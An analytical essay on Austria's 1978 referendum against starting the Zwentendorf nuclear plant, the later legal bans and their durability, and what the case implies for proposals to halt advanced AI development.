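# Austria's 1978 vote against the Zwentendorf nuclear plant as a precedent for refusing a technology

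## The reactor, the referendum and the ban

The Zwentendorf nuclear power plant stands on the Danube in Lower Austria, upstream of Vienna. Austria's electricity companies finished it in the late 1970s but never started it, because voters rejected a law that would have let it run. The vote, on 5 November 1978, was about 50.5 to 49.5 percent. Forty days later parliament banned nuclear power with an act known as the Atomsperrgesetz, and in 1999 it wrote a similar ban into the constitution.

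Zwentendorf is a case of technological restraint, a decision not to develop, or not to deploy, an attainable technology. Austria refused to deploy nuclear power, which had been developed years earlier and mostly in other countries. Because Austria stopped so late and has held to its refusal for nearly five decades, the case invites comparison with current proposals to halt or ban advanced artificial intelligence (AI). How good the comparison is depends on exactly what Austrians decided in 1978, and in what order.

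### The plant

Austria's power industry took up nuclear energy in the 1950s. Martinovsky's 2012 Vienna thesis, *Repräsentative Demokratie in Österreich am Beispiel der Volksabstimmung über das Kernkraftwerk Zwentendorf*, dates the search for sites to 1958, after which geologists assessed 29 places. The industry planned three plants, the first at Zwentendorf and another at St. Pantaleon, further up the Danube. An official geological opinion of 1962 had classed Zwentendorf as unsuitable, according to Alexander Tollmann, a geology professor who later led the campaign against the plant. The governor of Lower Austria, Andreas Maurer, still wanted it in his state. Approval came in 1969, while his party, the conservative People's Party, governed Austria alone.

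In February 1970 the utilities founded a joint company, the Gemeinschaftskernkraftwerk Tullnerfeld (GKT), to build and run the plant. The national electricity company, the Verbundgesellschaft, held half of it, and the power companies of seven of the nine states held the rest. The Verbundgesellschaft then asked for a two-year delay because the cost estimates had risen and it preferred to build a hydroelectric plant first. Industry and the state companies objected, warning of a power crisis, and the owners voted to build in March 1971.

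Construction began in April 1972. (Martinovsky puts it a year earlier, but also dates the first of the health ministry's 53 partial permits to April 1972.) The plant was a boiling-water reactor, in which water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam drives the turbine. It had an electrical capacity of 692 megawatts, enough for about 10 percent of Austria's electricity. In June 1978 the company's directors told a parliamentary committee that the plant, including fuel, would tie up about 8.5 billion schillings by the end of that year. Keeping it ready without running it would cost another 32 to 55 million schillings a month.

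### How agreement broke down

The Socialist Party under Bruno Kreisky inherited the project when it took office in 1970. For some years hardly anyone objected. A few hundred people protested at the building site in September 1970, but Heinz Fischer, the Socialists' leader in parliament, later recalled that the issue did not affect the 1975 election. Resistance grew first around the other site. In April 1975 Kreisky faced 3,500 people in a sports hall in Linz, most of them hostile to the St. Pantaleon plant, and soon afterwards the planners postponed that plant by two years.

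Kreisky had promised a public information campaign on nuclear power, and the government ran it from October 1976 to June 1977. It was designed to be fair. Officials had a known sceptic draft the questions, sorted them into ten topics, and gave each topic to a moderator who had to recruit scientists from both sides. But the public debates went wrong almost at once. The sociologist Helga Nowotny studied them at the time, and Martinovsky reproduces her findings. The organisers had hoped for undecided citizens but got organised opponents, who thought they were already well enough informed and wanted to argue. In Linz they occupied the platform and the evening ended early. In Vienna in January 1977 some 1,200 people forced their way in, voted out the chairman and turned the discussion to how to prevent Zwentendorf. The government cancelled the final event.

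Nowotny partly blamed the timing, because the plant was nearly complete and the debates looked like cover for a decision already made. Tollmann cites surveys in which the share of Austrians who thought nuclear plants more dangerous than other power stations rose from 55 percent in May 1975 to 64 percent after the campaign. Two surveys that far apart cannot show that the campaign caused the rise, and the debates reached only about 8,000 people directly, but the figures give no sign that the debates reassured the public.

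The protests now had a national organisation and drew larger crowds. By Tollmann's count, about 8,000 people converged on Zwentendorf in June 1977, 6,000 gathered outside the chancellery that October, and 5,000 stood before parliament in April 1978 to demand a referendum. Finding a site for the nuclear waste was also difficult. Mayors in the Waldviertel, a rural region in the north, refused a repository despite generous offers, and the mayor of Alberndorf offered a site but backed out after residents protested.

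In December 1977 the government sent parliament a 175-page report on nuclear power, *Bericht Kernenergie*, and conceded in the introduction that the public argument was legitimate. A subcommittee discussed the report for about 65 hours over 14 sessions and heard 20 experts and 35 representatives of the opponents, but reached no agreement.

By then the People's Party had changed sides. *1974–1978*, an online account by the House of Austrian History (hdgö) in Vienna, says the party turned anti-nuclear "overnight" under its chairman, Josef Taus. The parliamentary history looks more gradual. In committee, the party's energy spokesman criticized gaps in reactor safety and waste storage. The party then demanded a reactor safety law, regional emergency plans and a complete chain for reprocessing and storing spent fuel. It was setting conditions for nuclear power rather than rejecting it. Martinovsky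 notes that some of the party's leading figures with business ties would have liked the plant to run, but the party would not share responsibility for starting it.

The Socialists could still have started the plant on their own, since they held a majority in parliament and the authorities considered the legal requirements for operation met. But with an election due in 1979, Kreisky did not want to take sole responsibility for the decision. Fischer recalled visiting him in hospital after an operation, where Kreisky proposed a referendum. Kreisky said most people would surely vote yes and the People's Party would have to accept the result. Fischer objected that Austrians could only vote on a law, and that starting the plant required none. Kreisky replied that parliament passed laws for all sorts of nonsense and could surely invent one for this. On 22 June 1978 the party executive unanimously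 agreed to a referendum. Polls at the time put support for starting the plant at about 60 percent.

### The law and the vote

Fischer's objection explains the referendum's odd form. In Austria, this kind of referendum decides whether a bill becomes law. It takes place after the Nationalrat, the lower house of parliament, has passed the bill and before the federal president certifies it.

The Socialists therefore wrote a bill whose main purpose was to give people something to vote on. Under Section 1, any nuclear plant would also need permission by federal law, in addition to its ordinary permits, before it could start. Section 2 gave Zwentendorf that permission. Section 3, added during the debate, required the authorities to put health, safety and the environment first.

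The Nationalrat passed the bill on 28 June 1978 by 93 votes to 89, after more than eleven hours of debate (Nationalrat, 1978). The parties disagreed about the plant and the bill, but they voted unanimously to hold a referendum on it. Two of the yes votes came from Socialists from Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost state, where their own party had already declared against Zwentendorf. A Freedom Party deputy pointed out that the bill could not pass without them and said neither man could escape responsibility for that. One of the two, Heinz, called out that the Austrian people stood above two deputies.

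Opponents also attacked the way the bill was written. Alois Mock of the People's Party called it an administrative act dressed up as a law. The constitutional lawyer Manfred Welan argued that it combined two questions, since a voter might favour nuclear power and still reject this reactor at this site.

On 6 July the upper house, where the People's Party outvoted the Socialists, objected to the bill. The lower house could override the objection by repeating its decision, and the record of the Nationalrat (1978) for 7 July lists the resolution that did so. The president submitted this repeated decision to the voters. The ballot wording reproduced in *Volksabstimmungen* (Zeinhofer, 2020) gives the earlier date of 28 June but concerns the same bill. The ballot asked voters whether parliament's decision on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, with the start-up of Zwentendorf named in brackets,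 should become law.

Kreisky campaigned hard for a yes vote and in late October hinted that he might resign if he lost. According to the Interior Ministry, 1,576,709 people voted for the law and 1,606,777 against, or 49.53 to 50.47 percent. Turnout was 64 percent of about 5.08 million eligible voters. The margin was 30,068 votes, so the result would have been reversed if 15,035 people, about one in 212 of those who cast a valid vote, had switched from no to yes. There were 75,996 blank or spoiled ballots, more than twice the margin. Zeinhofer reports 800 yes votes and 804 no votes in the Upper Austrian town of Pregarten.

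The vote was far more lopsided in the states than nationally. The table shows each state's vote alongside its power company's share in the plant, using figures from Martinovsky and the official count.

| State | Share in GKT (%) | Turnout (%) | No votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vorarlberg | 1.67 | 75.8 | 84.4 |
| Tyrol | 13.34 | 44.5 | 65.8 |
| Salzburg | 2.50 | 61.0 | 56.8 |
| Upper Austria | 8.33 | 68.0 | 52.7 |
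| Lower Austria | 10.83 | 71.8 | 49.1 |
| Styria | 10.00 | 58.0 | 47.2 |
| Carinthia | 3.33 | 63.0 | 45.9 |
| Vienna | none | 63.7 | 44.6 |
| Burgenland | none | 68.0 | 40.2 |

Vienna voted for the plant by a margin of about 79,000 votes. Vorarlberg, with a seventh of Vienna's electorate, voted against it by about 87,000. Without Vorarlberg, the yes side would have won nationally by some 57,000 votes. The municipality of Zwentendorf voted 55.6 percent in favour, while the nearby town of Tulln voted 63.5 percent against.

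### The ban

The no vote did not make it illegal to start the reactor, because it rejected the whole bill, including section 1, which would have made permission by law necessary. The plant's legal position was the same as it had been in the spring, and it needed only its ordinary permits. Two writers on the referendum, Heinrich Neisser and Fritz Windhager, had pointed this out before the vote, and Tollmann had complained that a yes would settle the matter for good while a no would have no definite consequence for the plant.

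By Fischer's account, Kreisky and his colleagues feared on the night of the count that GKT might sue in the Administrative Court for its operating licence. The next day Kreisky proposed a law to rule that out, and the government's constitutional lawyers helped draft it within hours. Parliament passed the ban on 15 December 1978 without putting it to a public vote. According to the Naturschutzbund, an Austrian conservation society, the vote in Parliament was unanimous, although the parties had split 93 to 89 in June.

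The first section of the law, published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1978), forbids building installations to generate electricity for energy supply by nuclear fission, and forbids putting existing ones into operation. The second makes the federal government responsible for carrying out the law. In a December 1983 ruling, the Constitutional Court interpreted the ban as covering fission for the general energy supply, in the megawatt range (VfGH, 1983). The ban does not cover research, and Austria had run a research reactor at Seibersdorf since 1960. The court also found no breach of property rights. According to a summary in the legal database JUSLINE, it reasoned that the loss fell entirely on the public bodies that backed GKT, and that parliament had no duty to compensate the company.

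The Atomsperrgesetz contains no clause requiring a new referendum before any return to nuclear power, although some secondary accounts say it does. It also has no expiry date. It was an ordinary federal law that a later parliament could have repealed by simple majority, so any obligation to ask the voters again was political. Those who tried to undo it read it the same way. A 1980 petition, printed as the Nationalrat's *Volksbegehren betreffend die Aufhebung des Atomsperrgesetzes vom 15. Dezember 1978* (1980), proposed repeal by another ordinary law, without a referendum. In the mid-1980s, deputies who wanted a second referendum on Zwentendorf moved a separate constitutional law to hold one, as the agenda in the Nationalrat's *85. Sitzung NR XVI. GP* shows.

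The constitutional law of 1999 raised the legal barrier. Its text, in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (1999), repeats the ban on building or starting fission plants in slightly wider terms, since it speaks of producing energy and no longer only of electricity. The rest is new:

- Nobody may make, store, transport, test or use nuclear weapons in Austria, or set up facilities for stationing them.
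- Nobody may transport fissile material across Austrian territory, subject to obligations under international law. Material for purely peaceful uses is exempt, but the exemption excludes fuel for nuclear power and its waste.
- Legislation must ensure adequate compensation for damage in Austria from a nuclear accident, enforceable against foreign parties as far as possible.

This law has no referendum clause either, but it is harder to change because it is constitutional law, which takes a two-thirds majority in the Nationalrat to amend. A third of the members of either house can also demand a referendum on such a change. Since 1999, a minority in parliament has therefore been able to force a public vote, which the Atomsperrgesetz never required.

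## Why the no side won and why the decision lasted

The polls of June 1978 had pointed to a clear yes. Some researchers attribute the no side's win to a citizens' movement that changed people's minds, others to a protest vote against Kreisky, and others to the collapse of an agreement between the two big parties. All three groups may be right, because the margin was so thin that anything that moved 15,000 voters could have decided the result. The cause still matters for whether the decision would last, since voters who had changed their minds would be likely to stick to it, while those who had voted over party quarrels might well reverse it.

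### The citizens' movement

Austria's first opponents of nuclear power were mostly conservative nature and health campaigners, and few people listened to them. Natter (1987), in *Die “Bürger” versus die “Mächtigen”*, explains why. The larger farmers near Zwentendorf took their lead from the farmers' league of the People's Party, and the municipality, where many residents commuted to work elsewhere, hoped for jobs. The student left still believed in technical progress, and the press had little interest in the environment. Tauscher (2024), in *Performing a Nuclear Power Plant That Never Was One*, cites polls from the early 1970s in which half of the local population favoured the plant, 30 percent were neutral and only 20 percent opposed it.

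Vorarlberg was the first state to turn against nuclear power, over a plant that Switzerland planned at Rüthi, a few kilometres from the Austrian town of Feldkirch. Between 1972 and 1975 tens of thousands of people marched against the plant. A conservative environmental league organised the marches, and the state's largest newspaper supported them. The Austrian government eventually lodged an official protest, and the Swiss never built the plant. In Upper Austria, opponents of the St. Pantaleon plant ran a postal ballot in the village under a notary's supervision. About 70 percent of those asked replied, and 90 percent of the replies were against the plant.

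The left joined the movement after February 1975, when protesters occupied a reactor site at Wyhl in West Germany. From 1976 a national umbrella group held conservatives and Maoists together, largely by focusing on one demand, that Zwentendorf stay shut. The political scientist Herbert Gottweis, writing in Forum Politische Bildung's *1978* (1998), cites estimates that the movement included about 500,000 people at its height. In January 1978 activists uncovered a secret plan to deliver the reactor's fuel. The delivery went ahead by helicopter despite protests, and many people concluded that the government had already decided.

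The regional results are the best evidence of the movement's influence. Florian Bayer, in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* (2014), attributes Vorarlberg's 84.4 percent no vote to the Rüthi protests and the newspaper's consistent opposition to nuclear power. If Vorarlberg had voted no at the same rate as neighbouring Tyrol, the yes side would have won Austria by about 17,000 votes.

The pattern elsewhere is less clear. A 1979 analysis that Bayer summarises found more support for the plant in industrial centres and more opposition in farming areas, and found that support rose with distance from nuclear sites in Austria and abroad. But Vienna, about 35 kilometres from the reactor, and the municipality of Zwentendorf both voted in favour. Distance may therefore help explain the vote in the west, where people had Swiss and German plants in mind, but it explains little of the vote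 in the east.

### The vote against Kreisky

As the polls weakened, Kreisky hinted that he might resign and told reporters that a no would be a defeat for his party. He probably meant to bring out Socialist voters. Kriechbaumer and Müller, two of the historians whose accounts Tauscher compares, argue that he also gave People's Party supporters a reason to vote no, even if they had nothing against nuclear power. A 1979 voter study by Dieter Bichlbauer supports their argument. According to Natter, it found that People's Party supporters voted no in large numbers because Kreisky had committed himself so strongly and their own party was manoeuvring against him.

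The general election of May 1979, six months after the referendum, makes it very unlikely that the no vote expressed a general loss of confidence in Kreisky. The Socialists won 51.02 percent, the best result in their history. This does not rule out that some People's Party supporters voted no to hurt him, since they would have opposed him in May anyway. The December ban had also removed the issue by then, and his party occasionally presented Kreisky in the campaign as the man who would uphold the ban.

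The election also suggests that many Socialist supporters did not vote yes. The party won about 2.4 million votes in May, but only 1.58 million people had voted yes in November. Even if every yes vote had come from a Socialist, the equivalent of about a third of the party's voters would have stayed at home or voted no. Whatever effect Kreisky's hint of resignation had on his opponents, it failed to get many of his own supporters to vote yes.

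Bayer has another reason to distrust the popular story that Kreisky lost the vote single-handedly. Two days after the referendum, the People's Party was already accusing Kreisky in parliament of turning a factual question into a party matter, and Bayer thinks the story owes a good deal to that attack.

### The split between the parties

Parliament had unanimously passed the legal groundwork for nuclear power in the 1960s, and the unions and employers' associations wanted it too. This agreement broke down partly because of an election in Sweden. In 1976 the Social Democrats there lost power for the first time in decades, to opponents who had campaigned against nuclear energy. Kreisky feared the same fate if his party started Zwentendorf alone, and the People's Party chairman, Josef Taus, hoped to repeat the Swedish opposition's success. In the summer of 1978 Taus broke off talks with Kreisky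 and united his divided party behind its safety conditions.

The People's Party told its supporters to follow their consciences, and only Taus clearly backed a no vote. Bayer thinks this probably decided the result. The party had many supporters of nuclear power, but nobody mobilised them, and many people did not vote in districts where it dominated. The turnout of 44.5 percent in Tyrol, a party stronghold, fits this account. About 1.82 million eligible Austrians did not vote, and the yes side would have won if one in 60 of them had voted yes. District figures cannot show how these people would have voted, so Bayer's claim remains an inference.

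Anton Pelinka (1983), in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria*, also saw the campaign as an indirect contest between government and opposition. The unions and employers' associations backed the government and lost with it, which Pelinka took as a sign that voters had become less predictable. Bayer disagrees, pointing out that the two big parties still took 92.9 percent of the vote in 1979. On that view, Austrians were as attached to their parties as ever, and the referendum was close because one of the parties had stopped calling for a yes vote.

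The evidence suggests that the campaigners and the parties affected the outcome at different stages. Campaigners made nuclear power so contentious that the People's Party saw an advantage in abandoning it, and they had built the no majority in Vorarlberg years before Kreisky spoke of resigning. The quarrel between the parties then led to the referendum and probably kept many potential yes voters at home. The effect of Kreisky's talk of resigning is the hardest to judge, because it could have moved votes in both directions.

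### Seven years of attempts to reverse the decision

Bayer concludes that the argument over nuclear power continued for seven and a half years after the referendum, and that the political parties ended it, not the anti-nuclear movement. He searched the records of parliament from November 1978 to the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 for every debate on nuclear energy and compared what the parties said. His conclusion differs from the usual Austrian account, in which the movement won the referendum and the country has rejected nuclear power ever since. Even the unanimous ban of December 1978 was a truce, which all the parties supported because an election was a few months away and none of them expected to gain from the issue.

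The owners kept the plant ready to start. In 1980 the trade unions sponsored a petition to repeal the ban, and 421,282 people signed it. A rival petition to convert Zwentendorf into a conventional power station drew only 147,016 signatures, too few to go before parliament. Tauscher reports that parliament never decided on the unions' petition, which lapsed in 1983. By 1985 several polls showed a majority in favour of starting the plant. Bayer finds no sign that the anti-nuclear movement did anything to slow this shift in opinion, and says the movement had disappeared after the referendum. In 1984 many environmentalists were busy fighting a planned hydroelectric dam at Hainburg, east of Vienna.

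The parties' promises about procedure did more to protect the ban. In December 1978 speakers from both big parties said that only another referendum could reopen the question. The Socialists later added that they would call one only with a qualified majority in parliament. The ban itself did not require this, but the promises gave the People's Party a veto over any new referendum.

Fred Sinowatz, who followed Kreisky as chancellor in 1983, tried to reverse the decision. His coalition partner, the Freedom Party, opposed nuclear power, so he needed People's Party votes. The Socialists offered a free vote and adopted a referendum question that Taus had suggested. The People's Party replied that it would agree only to a bill from the whole government, which was impossible with the Freedom Party in the cabinet. Bayer suspects that the People's Party did not want to give the Socialists a victory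 after years of fighting. According to Tauscher, Kriechbaumer thinks the party was saving the issue as a bargaining point for a future coalition, since it also wanted the plant kept in working order.

On 21 March 1985 the motion for a second referendum received 91 votes to 90, about 30 short of the two-thirds majority it needed. During the debate the Socialist deputy Franz Köck said that more than 350 nuclear plants were operating worldwide and that nothing catastrophic had happened at any of them.

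The same month, the owners decided to wind up the company. They began selling the fuel and other parts of the plant, and the trained staff found work elsewhere in the energy industry or at German nuclear plants. From then on, reversing the decision would have required rebuilding a workforce and buying new fuel as well as changing the law.

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, thirteen months after Köck's speech. Within days of the scale of the disaster becoming known, the mayor of Vienna, both main presidential candidates and Sinowatz himself had called for a final end to Zwentendorf. Public support for the plant collapsed, and Bayer dates the end of the controversy to that month. Luck may have played a large part in why the decision lasted. If the People's Party had supplied the missing votes in 1985, Austria could have held a second referendum before Chernobyl, when polls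 pointed to a yes.

After that, politicians only strengthened the ban. Austria joined the European Union in 1995, which raised fears that foreign companies might use the single market to move nuclear material through the country or store it there. In 1997 parliament voted unanimously to keep Austria free of nuclear power, and it passed the constitutional law two years later.

### Refusal as part of national identity

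Ulrike Felt, who studies science and society at the University of Vienna, has tried to explain why the position became so stable. She uses the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term "sociotechnical imaginary", which means a society's shared vision of a desirable future to be reached through science and technology. Institutions support this vision, and people act it out in public. In *Analyzing the Social and the Technoscientific in the same Move*, Felt (2016) found that Austria had such a vision, built on the absence of certain technologies. Austrians came to see rejecting these technologies as something that set their country apart.

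Felt describes three stages. First, people as different as nuclear scientists and protesting mothers assemble a vision out of experience, expertise and ideas about how things ought to be. Others then rehearse it whenever an occasion arises until, in the third stage, it needs hardly any explanation or defence. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, for example, the Austrian chancellor spoke of a "coalition of reason against nuclear energy". Bayer (2015), in *Nuclear Energy Futures*, describes another such occasion. When the European Commission approved British subsidies for the Hinkley Point C reactor in October 2014, Austria's chancellor and vice-chancellor at once announced a legal challenge. The Greens backed them, while the Freedom Party used the decision to demand that Austria leave Euratom, the European nuclear treaty.

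Austrians later took the same stance against genetically modified crops. Bayer, drawing on Felt's work, says that the experience of rejecting nuclear power prepared the country to take a firm position against them. Forum Politische Bildung reports that a 1997 petition against gene technology collected 1,225,790 signatures, or 21 percent of the electorate, about five times as many as a petition for a nuclear-free Austria in the same year. These figures do not prove that one refusal led to the other, because worries about food and farming could have produced a large petition on their own.

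Austria's anti-nuclear identity displaced an earlier, pro-nuclear one. Bayer writes in a summary of his research that supporting nuclear technology was the obvious choice for an Austrian patriot in the mid-1950s. He and Felt argue in *Embracing the “atomic future” in post-World War II Austria* that the later rejection erased the memory of this enthusiasm. Austrians remember instead that the people saw through the experts and forced a change of policy.

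Bayer and Felt are compatible if each covers a different period. An identity built on refusal helps explain why nuclear power did not return after 1986, but it cannot explain why the ban survived before then, when the chancellor's party was trying to start the plant and polls were shifting in its favor. The ban survived those years because the parties could not agree on how to lift it.

### What the refusal cost

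*Austria's 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power*, an account by the Austrian anti-nuclear group PLAGE, describes "We can't waste all that money!" as the strongest argument for a yes. By the end of 1978, 8.5 billion schillings were tied up in the plant and its fuel. Most of this was a sunk cost that no later decision could recover, although the owners eventually got something back for the fuel and parts.

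The 14 billion schillings (1.02 billion euros) often cited for Zwentendorf is an approximate total that includes upkeep and the winding-up of the company. If it is comparable with the figure of about 8.5 billion for spending before the vote, about 5.5 billion was spent afterwards. At the monthly rate the directors estimated in 1978, keeping the plant ready for the 76 months to March 1985 would have cost between 2.4 and 4.2 billion. A large part of the spending after the vote therefore went on keeping open the option of starting the plant, and an immediate decision to dismantle it would have avoided much of that expense.

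Austria also had to do without Zwentendorf's electricity. To replace it, the utilities built a coal-fired power station nearby at Dürnrohr, which opened around 1987. New hydroelectric plants on the Danube opened at Melk in 1982 and Greifenstein in 1985. Austria also imported electricity, especially in winter, when its rivers carry less water. Over a full year, however, it usually exported more than it imported until about 2000. It has been a net importer in most years since, and some of what it buys comes from neighbours with nuclear plants.

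Some of the missing power may not have been needed. Natter mentions that during the dispute over Hainburg, the electricity industry discussed at an internal seminar how to get rid of a surplus, mainly by advertising electric heating.

The choice of replacement matters for health, because burning coal pollutes the air. A rough calculation shows how much could be at stake. A 692-megawatt plant running at 80 percent of capacity produces

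692 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 4.85 million megawatt-hours,

or about 4.85 terawatt-hours, in a year. Common estimates put the toll at about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, mostly from air pollution, and 0.03 for nuclear power, including major accidents. If coal had replaced the whole output, the difference would be

4.85 × (25 − 0.03) ≈ 121,

or about 120 extra deaths a year.

That estimate assumes that average coal power replaced all of the reactor's output, but the true figure depends on what actually ran in its place. If coal supplied half of the missing electricity and hydropower the rest, the estimate falls to about 60. Gas, at roughly 3 deaths per terawatt-hour, would give about 14. A new coal plant with good filters also does less harm than an average one, and Dürnrohr was not running for the first eight years or so after the vote. If Zwentendorf had run and Austria had exported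 the extra power, that power might have displaced coal in a neighbouring country, and the deaths caused by leaving the plant idle would have occurred there.

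## The case that Zwentendorf shows AI can be stopped

Austria gave up a working source of electricity and bore the cost. Many writers on technology doubt that any society can sustain such a refusal, and some extend that doubt to AI.

### The claim that useful technologies cannot be refused

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, argues in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* that "proliferation is the default" for technology. He is mainly concerned with general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy and lead to further inventions, as electricity did. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he counts 24 so far, from fire to the internet, all of which spread around the world. In his telling, the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, and Japan's shoguns kept the world out for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave in.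 Suleyman also argues that inventors cannot control what follows from their inventions. In an extract that Rowe (2025) reprints in *FROM THE PAGE*, he compares the bomb's designers, who had no power to prevent a nuclear war decades later, with Henry Ford, who had no control over car accidents.

He expects AI to be even harder to contain, because it has so many uses, develops so fast, gives small groups outsized power and increasingly acts on its own. But he still sees a stronger nation-state as the best hope for containment, according to a review from NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University.

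The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a more abstract version, the technological completion conjecture, in works including *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the claim that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological work does not cease. The conjecture gives no date, and it does not predict that every country will use a technology once someone has invented it.

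Zwentendorf therefore cannot refute Bostrom. Humanity already had the capability when Austria voted, since several countries were producing electricity from nuclear fission. Suleyman could also accept Austria as one more society that has held out for a while, because 48 years is short next to Japan's three centuries. The case does count against a cruder claim that people often draw from such arguments, that refusing a valuable technology is not a real option once it is available and powerful groups want it. Suleyman comes close to this claim when he writes that the option of "not building, saying no, perhaps even just slowing down" does not exist.

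### How writers on AI have used nuclear power

People who think AI can be stopped usually list technologies that societies have slowed or abandoned, and several of these lists include nuclear power. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) names about ten valuable technologies that she thinks have been held back by concerns about safety or ethics, including fracking, geoengineering and human cloning. Nuclear energy is also on her list, but she gives no country or date for it. She concludes that economic pressure to adopt a technology is weaker than people commonly think.

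AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, examined the nuclear case more closely in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger. It sorts countries by how they have treated nuclear power. France embraced it. The United States kept its plants but made new ones too expensive to build. Germany phased it out after Fukushima, and Italy has rejected it for decades. Heninger tries to estimate what each refusal cost. For Germany, he cites a calculation that closing half the country's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, came to about $0.2 billion.

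Heninger mentions Austria in one sentence, as one of five further countries where nuclear power is illegal. This brief treatment affects the lessons Heninger draws. One is that politicians and the public can react decisively to a warning shot, an alarming event that falls short of catastrophe. Italy's first nuclear referendum followed Chernobyl, and its second followed Fukushima, as did Germany's final decision. The project's index, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, dates resistance to nuclear power by the cancellation of a Californian plant in 1964, the Italian vote of 1987 and the German decision of 2011. Austria's vote does not fit the warning-shot pattern, because it came before Chernobyl and Fukushima. It fits another of Heninger's lessons much better, that small groups can block individual projects and then build a national movement on their success.

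A 2023 research project on AI protest also looked at Germany, and estimated that protests made the country's nuclear phase-out 10 to 30 percentage points more likely. The author spent only two to four hours on each case, so the range is an informed guess.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a much longer list in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), including Japan's 250-year firearms ban, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, French hovertrains and the many states that gave up nuclear weapons programmes. The list does not include Austria, or any other country's refusal of civil nuclear power. Maas notes that when a state abandons a technology, people tend to assume afterwards that it would never have worked, and so they underestimate how often restraint happens. Zwentendorf would help his case, because that assumption is hard to sustain about a plant that was ready to start when similar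 reactors were already running in West Germany.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligent AI. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call nuclear fission the classic example of a regulated technology. They argue that the United States essentially destroyed its own nuclear industry with burdensome rules. They regret this, and also think medicines and housing are overregulated, but they take it as proof that governments can hold a technology back. One objection is that people fear nuclear power because of the bomb, while AI reminds them of harmless chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the public does not yet understand the danger of AI. Their argument is about regulation in general, and they do not mention Austria either.

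Academic work on AI and nuclear technology mostly doesn't address a country's decision to do without nuclear power. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four groups, none of which covers such decisions: the early history of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Someone may have argued in print from Zwentendorf to AI, but the best-known writing about AI restraint shows no sign of it. The argument below is the one the Austrian record would support.

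### The argument from Austria

The argument has four premises:

1. Austria had finished and paid for the plant.
2. The government and the electricity industry wanted to run it.
3. The vote came before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.
4. Austria has kept to its refusal.

If all four are true, a democracy can refuse a useful technology at the last moment, against the wishes of powerful backers and without a disaster to prompt the refusal.

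The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Had Austria refused in 1970, it would have saved the whole cost of construction. By November 1978, most of that cost was sunk. Rejecting the plant could save only the future costs of running it and dealing with its waste, and meant giving up all of the electricity it would have produced. In purely financial terms, the case for starting the reactor had never been stronger than on the day of the vote. Supporters stressed the wasted money throughout the campaign, but voters still rejected the plant.

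Austria's late refusal does not quite show that a country can refuse a technology more easily at an earlier stage. Few Austrians paid any attention to nuclear power in 1970, when refusing would have cost little money. Building the plant gave opponents something definite to fight over, and the approaching start-up date gave them a reason to hurry.

The evidence for official support is strong. Chancellor Kreisky campaigned for the plant, as did the unions and the employers' associations. The House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* quotes a television advertisement that promised uninterrupted electricity and protection from blackmail by oil suppliers. Peter Weish, an anti-nuclear activist and academic, says in The Local's *Why is Austria so anti nuclear power?* (2021) that the government assumed most Austrians would be in favour. But Kreisky could have started the plant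 without a referendum, so voters overruled a government that had chosen to ask them, rather than one determined to start the reactor whatever they thought.

Austria's vote adds most to the cases that writers on AI already use because of its timing. The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, less than five months after the vote. Austrians had heard of smaller accidents, and everyone knew about Hiroshima, but no commercial nuclear plant had yet produced a disaster that frightened the world. Many supporters of an AI pause, a temporary halt to building more capable systems, fear that only an AI accident could bring one about. The Austrian vote is evidence against a general rule that people refuse a technology only after a disaster.

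The fourth premise weakens this a little. Austria rejected the plant without a major accident but probably needed Chernobyl to make that decision secure. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1987) reported that after the accident only 10 percent of voters still wanted to open Zwentendorf, and PLAGE put opposition to nuclear energy at a steady 85 to 90 percent between 1986 and 1998. The shortages predicted by the plant's supporters had also not come, which probably helped. According to Meadows, there were no brownouts and the economy did not collapse.

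The consensus survives, although it is no longer complete. In a recent debate in the Austrian Parliament, a speaker applauded by the Greens praised Austrians for recognising the problem early by voting against Zwentendorf, and rebuked another deputy for repeating what the speaker called the myths of the nuclear lobby.

With those qualifications, the argument is sound, but it shows only that late refusal is possible. One case is almost no evidence of how often similar attempts would succeed, especially when the vote was so close. The Austrian vote could easily have gone the other way, as a Swiss vote on nuclear power did. In February 1979, three months after the Austrian vote and before Three Mile Island, Swiss voters narrowly rejected an initiative that would have given people living near a planned nuclear plant a veto over it.

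Austria's vote shows that a democracy can turn down a valuable technology even after spending heavily on it, which removes one reason for not trying to stop AI. The claim that a ban on frontier AI, the most capable general systems of the day, could work also depends on AI resembling nuclear power in the ways that matter, which many people dispute.

### Other finished reactors that never entered service

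At least three other countries have finished a nuclear plant and never put it into commercial service, though Zwentendorf is an extreme case in some ways.

| Plant | Finished | Who stopped it | Nuclear power in the country afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwentendorf, Austria | 1978 | Voters in a national referendum, 1978 | Banned |
| Shoreham, United States | 1984 | New York State, in a settlement with the owner, 1989 | Continued at other plants |
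| Kalkar, Germany | 1985 | A state government that withheld permits; abandoned in 1991 | Continued at other plants until 2023 |
| Bataan, Philippines | mid-1980s | The new national government, 1986 | None in operation, but no lasting ban |

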